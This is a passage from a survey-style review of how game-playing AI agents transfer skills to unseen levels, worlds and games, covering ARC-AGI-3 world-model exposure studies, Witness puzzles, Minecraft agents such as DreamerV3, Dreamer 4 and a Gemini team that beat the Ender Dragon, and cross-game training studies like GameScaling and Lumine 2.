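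ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. Such rules can apply to layouts the model has never seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much smaller system that also relies on written rules. It tests ideas with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, without training any weights on the test games. It scored 75.56 on a public competition leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card.

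These scores show that a model can learn enough to win games it hasn't played before, but not how many times it had to see each rule applied or how much of its skill came from similar games in its training data.

### Counting exposures

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a program learns each rule of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The study separated learning the rules from choosing what to do. The programs were given recordings of people playing and predicted the next frame after each action. Such programs are called world models.

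A mechanic is a game rule made up of a condition and the change it causes. For example, when the player clicks on a tile (condition), it changes colour (change). An exposure is one occurrence of a mechanic in the learner's experience. Onoda and colleagues found the code for each mechanic in the game programs, replayed 279 recordings, and logged when each mechanic occurred and which cells it changed. This gave them 69 mechanics in 20 games, with nearly 50,000 exposures.

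Predictions were scored only on the cells that the mechanic changed. Most cells stay the same between frames, so a program that copies the last frame gets 98.8% of all cells right without learning any rules. An average over all the changed cells in a game would also be misleading, because it would mostly measure common mechanics such as movement.

If $a_m(i)$ is the accuracy on mechanic $m$ after $i$ earlier exposures, the running average up to exposure $k$ is

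$$\mathrm{LCA}_m@k = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} a_m(i),$$

leaving out any exposures with no visible change. LCA stands for "learning curve area". A mechanic reaches the criterion once this average is at least 70% and stays there. A program that is completely wrong on the first three exposures and right on the next seven would reach it at the tenth. The criterion therefore requires good predictions over a period, but not perfect knowledge of the rule.

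The researchers' own program, WARC, is a neural network with 35 million weights that takes the last three frames and actions as input. They first trained it on recordings of 16 or 17 other games. In a new game, it predicts each frame before receiving it, then adjusts its weights in 20 small steps using recent and older examples from the same recording. It starts each recording with the original weights.

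WARC brought only about a fifth of the mechanics to the criterion within 10 exposures, but half within 36 and 62% within 100. The table compares WARC with two altered versions and three other methods. The first two columns give the average accuracy over all mechanics up to exposures 10 and 100. The last column gives the share of mechanics that ever reached the criterion.

| Method | Up to exposure 10 | Up to exposure 100 | Reached the criterion |
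|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | 53.1% | 73.8% | 68.6% |
| WARC with no learning in the new game | 17.5% | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| WARC with no earlier training | 16.4% | 36.8% | 24.2% |
| Look-up of earlier examples | 24.7% | 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a language model | 31.1% | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| DreamerV3's world model | 22.2% | 27.1% | 1.4% |

Without practice in the new game, WARC's accuracy barely rose, no matter how many exposures it had. It could learn from the same exposures without its earlier training, but much more slowly.

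The headline figures are somewhat inflated because they come from learning curves averaged over several recordings. When Onoda and colleagues calculated the average accuracy up to exposure 100 for each recording separately, WARC's figure fell from 73.8% to 63.2%. Also, 21 of the 69 mechanics are counters, such as a bar that shrinks as the player uses up steps, and these are easier to predict than most other mechanics.

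### Looking up or learning

The look-up method tests whether a program could succeed by memory alone. It stores every earlier change in the recording. To predict a cell, it finds earlier cells with the same 3 by 3 surroundings after the same type of action and copies the most common result. This is more flexible than remembering whole frames, because a match can come from anywhere on the board, but it reached the criterion for only about ten of the 69 mechanics, and most of those were counters.

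Onoda and colleagues also sorted WARC's predictions by what was new about them. A prediction counted as a repeat if the same key had already moved the object between the same two places, or if the player had already clicked the same object at the same cell. The table gives the average accuracy up to exposure 100, excluding the first exposure.

| What was new | Moves | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a repeat) | 96.2% | 72.9% |
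| The position or the cell clicked | 90.4% | 52.8% |
| The direction or the object clicked | 71.4% | 34.3% |

WARC had therefore learned more than a list of past events. If it had seen an object move left in one place, it could usually predict the same move elsewhere. Its predictions were less reliable when the object moved in a new direction, and it got only about a third of the changed cells right when the player clicked a new object.

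In another test, WARC learned from the first level of one recording and then predicted other people's recordings with no more practice. The more exposures it had, the better it predicted, even for changes it had never seen. On the second level, which has a different layout, accuracy was slightly lower for key presses and much lower for clicks.

### Why repeated rules help when situations don't repeat

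A game could have a board of 30 tiles, each black or white, where clicking a tile switches its colour. The board has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, arrangements, so a player will rarely see the same one twice by chance. But every click shows the same mechanic, so 30 clicks give 30 examples of it. A learner can use all of them if it recognises that the result depends only on the clicked tile.

Onoda and colleagues write this in general form. In state $s_t$, the player takes action $a_t$, and $M_t$ is the set of mechanics whose conditions hold. The next state is the old one with all their changes applied:

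$$s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus \bigcup_{m \in M_t} e_m(s_t, a_t),$$

where $e_m$ is the change that mechanic $m$ makes. There can be a vast number of states but only a handful of mechanics, so practice in one state can improve predictions in many others.

To check that WARC was learning from the exposures themselves, the researchers removed all examples of one mechanic at a time from its practice but let it learn from the rest of the recording. Its accuracy on the missing mechanic stayed close to that of the version with no practice, so general familiarity with a game did little to help it predict a mechanic it hadn't practised.

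A learner can also apply a rule too widely. Once WARC had learned how an object moved, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it met. It left unchanged only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the version with no practice in the game. It had learned how the object moved, but not that it moved only if nothing was in the way. After five or more blocked moves, it did at least as well as the version with no practice.

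### Rules that fire once per level

Onoda and colleagues left out mechanics that occur fewer than three times in a typical recording, such as picking up the only key in a level, because they recur too rarely to measure what a program has learned. They also left out the rule for reaching the goal, which applies once per level.

These rare rules can matter most to winning. The player sees the level end on reaching the goal, but may not know what the goal was. Suppose a level ends when the player puts a red block on a red square in the top corner. The goal may be to match the colours, to reach the corner or to cover every square, and the player can't tell which from one success. The player has to choose among them in the next level, where the layout is different.

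The researchers also tested how much play improves with better prediction. They added WARC to a simple program that explores a game by trying new actions, and had the program prefer actions whose predicted results were unfamiliar. The program cleared the first level in 46% of its runs, up from 30%, but its efficiency score rose only from 0.17 to 0.52 out of 100. With a perfect predictor in place of WARC, the score was still only 1.44, and the program cleared no levels in four of the 20 games. GPT-6 Astra's far higher scores, on a different set of ARC-AGI-3 games, therefore required much more than accurately predicting the result of each move.

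### Witness and the Procgen result

*WITNESS* reports an experiment that seems to contradict Procgen. In its puzzles, which are based on the video game *The Witness*, the player draws a path across a grid from start to finish. Each game has hidden rules about which paths are valid. If the player submits a wrong path, the game marks the cells that broke a rule. The player receives the board as text and can keep notes about possible rules from one level to the next.

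Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, on 22 of these games. The levels stayed the same throughout training. For four of the games, they reserved a second set of levels with the same rules but different boards. The table gives the average number of levels the model completed over those four games.

| Amount of training | Training levels | Reserved levels |
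|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 rounds | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 30 rounds | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Almost all of the gain after 10 rounds carried over, and the gap between the two sets didn't grow with further training. Ning and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need a greater variety of levels and can concentrate on varying the rules.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers didn't train a second model on extra levels, so they can't say whether doing so would have helped. Scores were noisy, and almost two-thirds of the gain on reserved levels after 10 rounds came from one game. The labels on the results also suggest that in two of the four games the two sets differed in only two levels, which would make the test much easier.

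If the result holds up, pretraining is one of several possible reasons it differs from Procgen's. Procgen's networks began with random weights and had to learn from the training levels what a wall or an enemy looked like. Qwen3.8-27B could already read a description of a board, count and follow instructions. Memorising a route may be the easiest thing for a new network to learn, while training may more easily improve the skills a pretrained model already has.

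The exposure study offers some support for this. Earlier training on other games doubled WARC's average accuracy up to exposure 100, in the same games and with the same exposures, and improved its predictions of changes it hadn't seen. But pretraining didn't remove the gap between familiar and unfamiliar changes, and it isn't always enough for learning to begin. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller pretrained model, didn't improve under the same training as Qwen3.8-27B.

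The type of game may matter as well. A Witness player can stop to think, try a level several times and learn from the cells marked as wrong. Procgen requires reacting to a moving picture, and the usual test doesn't let the player work out a level over several attempts. Text also helped the untrained Qwen3.8-27B, whose score on unfamiliar games fell from 6.4 to 1.0 when Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with the raw grid.

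The two tests also differed greatly in how much opportunity they gave for memorisation. A Procgen program that trains for 200 million steps on 200 levels averages a million steps on each. Qwen3.8-27B played each game eight times per round and could take at most 300 actions on a level each time. It had therefore taken no more than 24,000 actions on any level after ten rounds, and no more than 72,000 after 30. It may have had too little practice to memorise the boards.

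The difference in practice and the weakness of the Witness test are enough to explain the conflict, though pretraining probably contributed. Researchers could separate these causes by training a pretrained network and a fresh one on the same games, each on a few levels and then separately on many, with equal practice. If pretraining is the explanation, extra levels should help the fresh network much more than the pretrained one.

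### Learning to find rules or to follow them

Ning and colleagues also tested the trained model on 17 private games whose rules weren't in its training. Its score over the first five levels rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100, and the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. The training transferred to new rules, but from a very low starting point.

The researchers told the model the rules of a separate set of eight games to find out more about what it had learned. As a control, they gave it general advice of the same length.

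| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after 10 rounds | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |

Giving Qwen3.8-27B the rules helped it little before training but more than doubled its score afterwards. The training therefore seems to have improved its ability to follow rules more than its ability to discover them. Claude Opus 5 could already follow the rules almost perfectly, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

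Training on a variety of rules may still teach some general skill at discovering them. The trained model also scored an average of 4.1 percentage points higher on four other tests of rule discovery and hypothesis testing, with the clearest gains in solving ciphers and choosing informative experiments. In the exposure study, Onoda and colleagues found that a few recordings of each of 20 games generally prepared a version of WARC better than many recordings of fewer games, when the total amount of earlier training was similar. That comparison used only five test games.

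High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't guarantee high scores on every game with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra solved 23% of the levels in the private Witness games, and the best of the 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 24%. Each run ended at the first failed level, and all later levels counted as unsolved. The harness also prevented models from running code. When another harness allowed it, Claude Opus 5's score over the first five levels rose from 30.6 to 68.1, mostly because programs searched for valid paths.

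### What these games leave out

In ARC-AGI-3, the picture shows almost the whole state, nothing changes until the player acts, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. A learner can therefore compare the board before and after each action and look for the condition that caused a change. Onoda and colleagues haven't tested WARC in games with chance events or continuous movement.

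In StarCraft, the fog of war often hides the condition a rule depends on, so a program could lose many squads on the same ramp without learning when to expect an ambush. The program also can't stop the game to test an idea, as a player can in ARC-AGI-3 or Witness.

StarCraft also exposes a program to some mechanics much more often than others. The program sees what a worker costs many times in a match, so it would reach 36 exposures quickly, but it might meet a dark templar attack only once in dozens of matches. Unlike a fixed mechanic, an opponent's strategy can also change as soon as the program learns to respond to it. SMACv2 uses real StarCraft II units, but its fights cover only micromanagement.

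Minecraft's crafting rules are closer to the mechanics in these small games, since they are the same in every world. But the player must first find the materials, and thousands of steps may pass between useful events. A program that learns a recipe after a few exposures could still fail to find the materials for it, such as iron.

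## Minecraft agents: what they reuse in a world they have never seen

An iron pickaxe takes the same materials in every Minecraft world, but the iron is in a different place each time. In a new world, an agent (a program that observes the game and chooses actions) can therefore reuse what it has learned about materials and tools, but not about places.

### From bare hands to a diamond

Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 a reward for each of 12 items on the way from a log to a diamond. The table gives the main recipes. A player gets cobblestone by mining stone.

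| To make | The player needs |
|---|---|
| Crafting table | 4 planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone |
| 3 iron ingots | 3 iron ore, fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks |

One log gives four planks, and two planks make four sticks. The three pickaxes need six sticks, which take four planks because sticks are made four at a time. The crafting table and the wooden pickaxe bring the total to 11 planks, or three logs. If the player also burns two planks in the furnace, the total rises to four logs.

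The recipe for an iron pickaxe is the same in every world, and blocks and monsters also follow fixed rules. A program that makes the pickaxe in 100 worlds therefore gets 100 examples of the recipe, though it may never follow the same route twice.

How much an agent has to learn also depends on how it connects to the game. An agent with a native interface plays from screen images with a keyboard and mouse, as people do, so it must learn to recognise a tree and keep the crosshair on its trunk. If the agent has a code interface instead, it reads the game's data and issues commands such as "walk here". One command can find the tree and another can dig. Luo and colleagues argue that any comparison of agents must account for how perception, planning, memory and action are divided up.

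### Imitating recorded play

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), from 2022, uses Minecraft's native keyboard and mouse interface and learns by imitating people. OpenAI hired people to play Minecraft and recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a network to infer a player's actions from video alone, then used that network to label 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. OpenAI trained VPT's policy to predict the labelled actions.

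Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested a version of VPT trained by imitation alone, with extra training on videos of the early game. Each test started with an empty inventory in a random world and lasted 60 minutes. VPT got sticks in 53% of tests but rarely anything further along the chain. The little stone and iron it got came from lucky events, such as a monster exploding or a chest of loot turning up.

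One likely reason is that an image doesn't show what the player was trying to do. A person facing a tree may be about to chop it down or walk past it, and a policy that imitates many people will do some of each. Hafner and colleagues trained another imitation policy that received the current task as an additional input. It did better than VPT with less than a hundredth as much video, though it also learned from people's real actions instead of inferred ones.

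OpenAI trained VPT further with reinforcement learning, after which it could obtain diamonds. The extra training took nine days on 720 graphics processors, according to Hafner and colleagues.

### Practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3 learned to obtain diamonds without recordings of human play, using one graphics processor for nine days. As it plays, it trains a world model to predict what happens next and the rewards. It then trains its policy on predicted sequences of about 16 steps, which is less than a second of play. Another network estimates the rewards after each sequence ends.

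The intermediate rewards matter because DreamerV3 values later rewards less, with $\gamma = 0.997$. A reward $n$ steps away counts for $0.997^n$ of its value. At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for about 2.7%. Experienced people need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to get a diamond, and a reward that far away would count for

$$0.997^{24{,}000} \approx 10^{-31}.$$

If the diamond alone earned a reward, DreamerV3 would get almost no feedback for chopping down its first tree. By rewarding all 12 items, the researchers gave it some of the knowledge that holds in every world, namely which items lead to a diamond. It still had to learn how to get each item and how many it needed.

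DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in each of its ten training runs within 100 million steps, while PPO and two other standard algorithms found none. Each episode takes place in a new world and lasts at most 36,000 steps, so each run covered more than 2,700 worlds. DreamerV3 therefore couldn't succeed by memorising a map. By the end of training, it still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

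DreamerV3 played Minecraft through a partly simplified interface. It received a small image of the game and exact counts of the items in its inventory, and it crafted items with single commands. The researchers also changed how blocks break so that it didn't have to hold a key down for long.

Dreamer 4, from the 2025 paper, uses the game's native interface and never plays the real game during training. It learned its world model from 2,541 hours of the recordings OpenAI made for VPT. It then imitated recorded actions for 20 tasks before practising those tasks inside the world model with reinforcement learning.

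In the same test as VPT, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of 1,000 episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. A policy built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

Dreamer 4 went on to get a diamond only about once in every 40 times it made an iron pickaxe. At that point the player has nothing left to craft, but still has to dig deep, find the ore and survive. Success fell most sharply at this stage, which depends most on the particular world. Limited time or too few recordings of people mining diamonds could also have contributed.

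During the tests, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of prompts that specified which task to pursue next. The result shows that it could carry out the steps in new worlds, but not that it had learned their order. Its 0.7% success rate can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the two programs had different controls, time limits and training.

Hafner and colleagues also tested transfer between parts of Minecraft. Besides the ordinary Overworld, the game has the Nether, an underworld full of lava, and the End, home of the Ender Dragon. They trained a world model on videos of all three but gave it the players' actions only for the Overworld. Action data for all three places would have raised the model's image similarity scores in the Nether and the End. The Overworld actions alone produced 76% of that gain on one measure and 80% on another.

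Pressing the forward key has the same effect everywhere, so the model could combine what it had learned about the controls with what it had learned from videos of the new places. The videos were necessary because a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether's scenes poorly.

### A planner that directs a learned controller

A language model can work out the order of an agent's steps, replacing a fixed list of prompts, while a faster network handles the keyboard and mouse. TaskFrame and HiSTEVE, both from 2026, use this two-level design through the native interface.

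Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TaskFrame*, trained a planner to turn a goal and a screenshot into a list of steps. A recording of human play shows only one order of steps, although others may work equally well. Their training reward therefore distinguishes necessary order from habit. For a plan with the right number of steps, it is

$$R = 0.3 + 0.7\,(0.8\,S_{\text{dep}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{conv}}),$$

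where $S_{\text{dep}}$ is the share of necessary orderings that the plan respects and $S_{\text{conv}}$ is the share of optional orderings that match the recording.

Suppose a recorded player chopped down a tree, made a crafting table, made a wooden pickaxe and killed a cow. A plan that kills the cow first breaks all three optional orderings but no necessary ones, and scores 0.86. A plan that makes the pickaxe before the crafting table scores lower, at 0.81, although it breaks only one of the three necessary orderings. The reward therefore gives more weight to the order that holds in every world than to one player's habits.

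The controller receives each step as a set of numbers and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. When tested on killing an animal or a zombie, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA, the best of the other agents tested. The targets stood a few blocks away and the player already held a sword, so the tests measured control but not searching.

When Wang and colleagues gave the controller no goal, its success rate fell to 25%, and when they gave it the wrong goal, the rate fell to 13%. The controller had therefore learned to follow different goals instead of just attacking whatever was in view. TaskFrame can't detect when a step is finished or make a new plan after a failure, so it needs outside help to complete a chain of steps such as the one from cutting down a tree to mining a diamond.

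In the agent from *HISTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o chooses a step and a smaller model carries it out. Another network estimates from recent images whether the step is complete. The system then checks the screen and moves on, tries again or makes a new plan.

HiSTEVE's memory keeps landmarks, which apply only to the current world, separate from the order in which steps must be done, which holds in every world and can be reused in new ones. The records of step order leave out exact coordinates and camera directions. In the tests, HiSTEVE also couldn't look up its earlier attempts in the same world, so it couldn't replay a route.

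HiSTEVE reached the final goal in 25.0% of attempts at 14 long tasks, such as making an iron tool or finding the way back to a camp. A version that used the same planner and controller but switched steps after a fixed time reached it in 10.7%. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same controller without the full system scored 14.3%, so the gain could be nearer 11 points than 14. The experiment changed memory, checking and replanning together, so it doesn't show how much the reusable memory helped.

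Better control alone did not improve results on long tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the controller's score on short tasks from 65.1% to 80.7%, but its score on the long tasks stayed at 14.3%.

Tang and colleagues also found that learning one use of the mouse can interfere with another. Moving the mouse normally turns the player's view, but it moves a cursor when the inventory is open. A controller that represented both kinds of movement in the same way scored 41.1% on the short tasks. Giving each kind its own representation and some separate weights raised the score to 80.7%.

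### Practice in generated games

An agent can also improve its control by practising outside Minecraft. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, built 16 small games that require aiming, fighting, driving, navigating and using menus. The software varies the games' layouts, colours, camera angles and control sensitivity. Player-1 first imitated recordings of people playing 172 games, then practised in these 16 games with reinforcement learning.

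The researchers tested two sizes of Player-1 on 300 Minecraft tasks through the native interface. The 200 combat tasks supplied weapons and armour, and the 100 gathering tasks required the agent to collect items such as a log. The table shows success rates before and after practice in the small games.

| Model | Combat | Gathering | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, before | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
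| 9 billion weights, after | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion weights, before | 30.3% | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| 35 billion weights, after | 55.6% | 12.0% | 41.0% |

Combat accounts for about 95% of the smaller model's improvement. Five of the small games involve combat, including duels with swords and spears, so skill at aiming and striking probably carried over. Gathering improved much less. Even a capable player might fail to find some materials within the limit of 1,000 decisions, or 50 seconds of game time. The game advanced only when the model made a decision, so the test didn't measure its speed.

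Player-1 had already seen Minecraft during imitation training, which included some of the VPT recordings. The researchers excluded Minecraft only from the reinforcement learning stage. The smaller model scored 51.7% on a set of 100 tasks with the imitation stage and 16.7% without it.

Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of practice games while keeping the number of episodes the same. Success on those 100 tasks was 17.7% before practice, 39.3% after practice in two games and 51.7% after practice in all 16. The two games, a two-dimensional shooting game and a three-dimensional navigation game, produced almost two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers credit the variety of games for the increase, but the larger sets also added games that resemble Minecraft combat more closely, so similarity may explain part of the remaining improvement.

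Generated games can supply demonstrations too. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), scripted experts play automatically generated games, and a visual policy learns to imitate the experts. The method needs no new recordings of people and no reinforcement learning in the target game.

### Stored programs

A program can also be a reusable skill. Voyager (2023) uses a language model to write programs that control a Minecraft bot through Mineflayer, an open-source library, and saves them in a growing collection.

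A program for collecting wood, for example, could find the nearest log, walk to it, dig it out and repeat until the player has four. It searches for logs each time it runs instead of storing their locations, so it can work in a new world without further training.

Hafner and colleagues write that Voyager got about as far along the chain of items as DreamerV3. But Voyager used ready-made Mineflayer commands to act in the game, while DreamerV3 had to learn how to move and dig, so the similar results don't show that the two learned equally much.

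### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published the longest well-documented example of this approach. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents killed the Ender Dragon, the usual way to finish the game, in a randomly generated world. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The paper is best read as a case report because it follows a single run in detail and has no comparison group.

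Each agent controlled one player by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer and reading the text that came back, such as its position, its inventory or an error message. A typical program ran for about half a minute. The agents received one paragraph about the objective, with no strategy or human-written skills. They could talk through the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory.

The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs, including some that counted items or kept a player afloat in water. Another contained a fix for a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command. One agent had warned the others about the quirk nineteen minutes into the run and explained how to avoid it, and the helper function later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. The agents also made a counter that stopped leftover code from interfering with new programs, and 1,519 programs referred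 to it.

The agents also wrote rules after failures. When a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items, one agent posted a rule for the team. Two minutes later another posted the cause and a fix. The dragon killed the players 69 times, and between attempts they recorded rules, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive and to approach the dragon only while it is perched.

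The helper functions and dragon rules would be useful in any Minecraft world. The notes also held the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers, which saved time during this run but would be useless in another world. Both kinds of note helped the agents in situations they hadn't met before.

Knowing a general fact didn't ensure that the agents used it in time. Crystals on top of ten pillars heal the dragon, which is common knowledge among Minecraft players and was probably in the model's training data. The agents opened the portal to the End after about 13 hours, but none of them pointed out that the crystals were keeping the dragon at full health until about 21 hours in. They then spent almost five hours destroying the crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after they destroyed the last one.

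### Finding a stronghold with two lines

To reach the End, the agents had to find a stronghold, an underground structure with a portal inside. Its location depends on the world, but an item called an Eye of Ender, when thrown, always flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two eyes from different places and recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds.

Each flight gives a line on the map, and the stronghold should lie where the lines cross. If the agent throws the eyes from points $P_1$ and $P_2$ and they fly in directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, the crossing satisfies

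$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2.$$

Each point has an east–west and a north–south coordinate, so this is two equations with two unknowns, the distances $t_1$ and $t_2$. The first throw gave $P_1 = (17.5, -164.5)$ and $u_1 = (0.3237, -0.9461)$. With the second line, the agent's program found that $t_1$ was about 1,280 metres, which put the crossing at

$$(17.5 + 1280 \times 0.3237,\; -164.5 - 1280 \times 0.9461) \approx (432, -1376).$$

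The portal room was at $(463, -1406)$, so the estimate was off by

$$\sqrt{31^2 + 30^2} \approx 43 \text{ metres}.$$

Some of the 43 metres may not have been measurement error, because a stronghold has many rooms and the eyes may not have been pointing at the portal room. The estimate left a much smaller area to search, since a circle with a radius of 43 metres has about one nine-hundredth of the area of one with a radius of 1.3 kilometres, the distance from the agents' village to the crossing.

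The agent worked out where a stronghold was in a world nobody had seen by combining a fixed rule of the game with general geometry. The same program would work in other worlds with new measurements. However, Minecraft players have long found strongholds this way, so the agent may have recalled the method instead of inventing it. It still had to write working code and get the eyes of ender to fly from two suitable places.

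### Help from the interface and from prior knowledge

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon already knew a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. The run therefore tested whether the model could turn this knowledge into working programs, not whether it could learn an unfamiliar game. The agents also had a web search tool, but no program used the web, and no search appears in the chat or in an independent monitoring agent's report.

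The code interface gave the agents information that no player can see, including blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Mineflayer's navigation plugin also planned their routes. A native agent would have to find ore and avoid cliffs by looking at the screen, which Faldor and colleagues describe as much harder. They also set the game to Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

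Two community projects had reported killing the dragon earlier. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other combined a planner with a model that selected actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for speedrunning. The developer can prepare for a fixed world's layout, so that result is weaker evidence of transfer to new worlds. The Claude agent played on a harder setting than the Gemini team but had more specialised tools, and neither difference alone is enough to decide which result is more impressive.

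### What a single run can establish

The Gemini run shows that general-purpose coding agents can finish Minecraft in a new, randomly generated world through a code interface, but not how often they would succeed. Faldor and colleagues report the first attempt they launched, so they didn't pick the best of many. Still, an agent that finishes only one run in five could succeed on its first attempt.

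The run is also evidence that knowledge learned mostly from text and code can transfer to playing in a new world. But we can't tell from it how much the agents' own notes and helper functions contributed, because no team played without them.

Researchers could test this by starting several teams in new worlds, giving half of them the first team's general rules and helper functions, and comparing how long each half takes. Also changing some recipes or monster behavior would show whether the agents can learn new rules when their prior knowledge of Minecraft is wrong.

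## Training on some games and testing on others

An agent in a new Minecraft world can still use what it knows about Minecraft's controls and recipes. Most of that knowledge no longer applies when researchers test the agent on a game left out of training. Such tests can show whether practice in many games makes an agent better at games in general or only at the ones it practised.

### One network for many games

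In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, control robots and process language. Luo and colleagues point out that sharing weights across tasks doesn't alone show transfer to unseen games, because the network may have been trained on every game it plays.

Multi-Game Decision Transformers, from the same year, did include a test on new games. The researchers trained a network on recorded play from 41 Atari games, then fine-tuned it on five others. A decision transformer predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and a target score. A high target makes the network imitate the better play in its recordings, but doesn't provide useful moves that the recordings lack.

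The five new games used the same joystick and button as the other 41, so the network didn't have to learn new controls. It was also fine-tuned on the new games, so this was not a zero-shot test.

Many later agents use a keyboard and mouse, which thousands of games share. *Game-TARS* (2025) compared this interface with one in which the agent selects on-screen objects to act on. The keyboard-and-mouse version did worse with little training data but nearly caught up after training on many games, and data from other games helped it substantially.

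### The GameScaling study

Adding new games to a training set usually makes it both larger and more varied, so either change could explain a better score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues separated the two in their 2026 GameScaling study. The team consists of AI researchers from the Chinese game company miHoYo and university collaborators, according to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026).

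They further trained pretrained models on up to 1,600 hours of recordings of people playing. Across 120 configurations, they varied the amount of data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model. If one model were trained on 1,600 hours from a single game and another on 20 hours from each of 80 games, the amount of data would be the same, so any difference in the results would have to come from the games themselves.

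Luo and colleagues report that more data improved play in the games that the recordings came from, while more variety improved play in related worlds but helped little in distant ones. In one example, apparently from the same study, 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not make an AI good at other games (Kaneko, 2026, *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*). Minecraft players mine, build, fight, farm and explore, so variety within one game seems to be a poor substitute for variety across games.

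Training also went through two phases. In the early "interface phase", the models learned to handle the controls and improved in many worlds, including some missing from the recordings. In the later "world phase", they improved only in the worlds they had trained on and in related ones.

For example, a model that learns from a fantasy game might first learn how far to move the mouse to face a doorway, which is useful in any game with a similar camera. Later it might learn how one kind of monster moves before attacking, which would help in that game and perhaps its sequel but not in a racing game. A researcher who tested the model only during the first phase might wrongly expect its score in unseen games to keep rising.

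All the configurations started from pretrained models, so the study measures what recordings of play add to a model's existing knowledge. It gives less evidence about what a network could learn from games alone.

### NitroGen, SIMA 2 and Lumine 2

*NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned by imitating 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. Software worked out the players' actions from the videos. After fine-tuning on unseen games, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a relative increase of 52%.

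This is the best case, and it depends on further practice in the new game. The comparison also leaves out NitroGen's 40,000 hours of earlier training. The skills that carried over were probably vision and control. According to Luo and colleagues, NitroGen reacts to a short stretch of recent play and takes no instructions, which limits long-range planning.

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions, in games it hadn't trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game, and a research version of Minecraft. It completed more tasks in these games than the first SIMA did. But SIMA 2 was the first version built on Gemini, a large pretrained model, so the improvement may have come from understanding the instructions better or already knowing about Minecraft. Comparing the two versions can't separate these effects from the effect of skills learned in other games.

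*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. Working from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, it completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. It also completed the story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion that was not in its training data.

An expansion adds places, characters and missions but keeps the original game's controls, menus and style of combat. Phantom Liberty therefore tests new tasks in a familiar game, as do the side quests that Gamer's developers held out from Honkai: Star Rail. The change was bigger for Lumine 2, which played Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero without having trained on either. Zou reports hours of meaningful progress in unseen games like these. We would need to see how the model plays without training on the other 134 games to tell how much of that progress came from them.

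Zou also finds that controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle. Lumine 2 keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and a coarser one of several minutes, and its recurring failures come from memory and from difficulty learning during play. This fits the GameScaling result, since control seems to carry over most widely.

### Game2Player

*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. The researchers used AI agents to turn 568 web games into environments with 3,436 tasks, such as building four towers or destroying forty bricks. Software measures progress on each task by reading the game's internal data.

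Two kinds of player then produced 307 hours of recordings. The first kind was a program that played in real time, and a coding agent wrote a separate one for each game. The second was a model that paused the game to choose each action from screenshots and noted its reasons. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate both.

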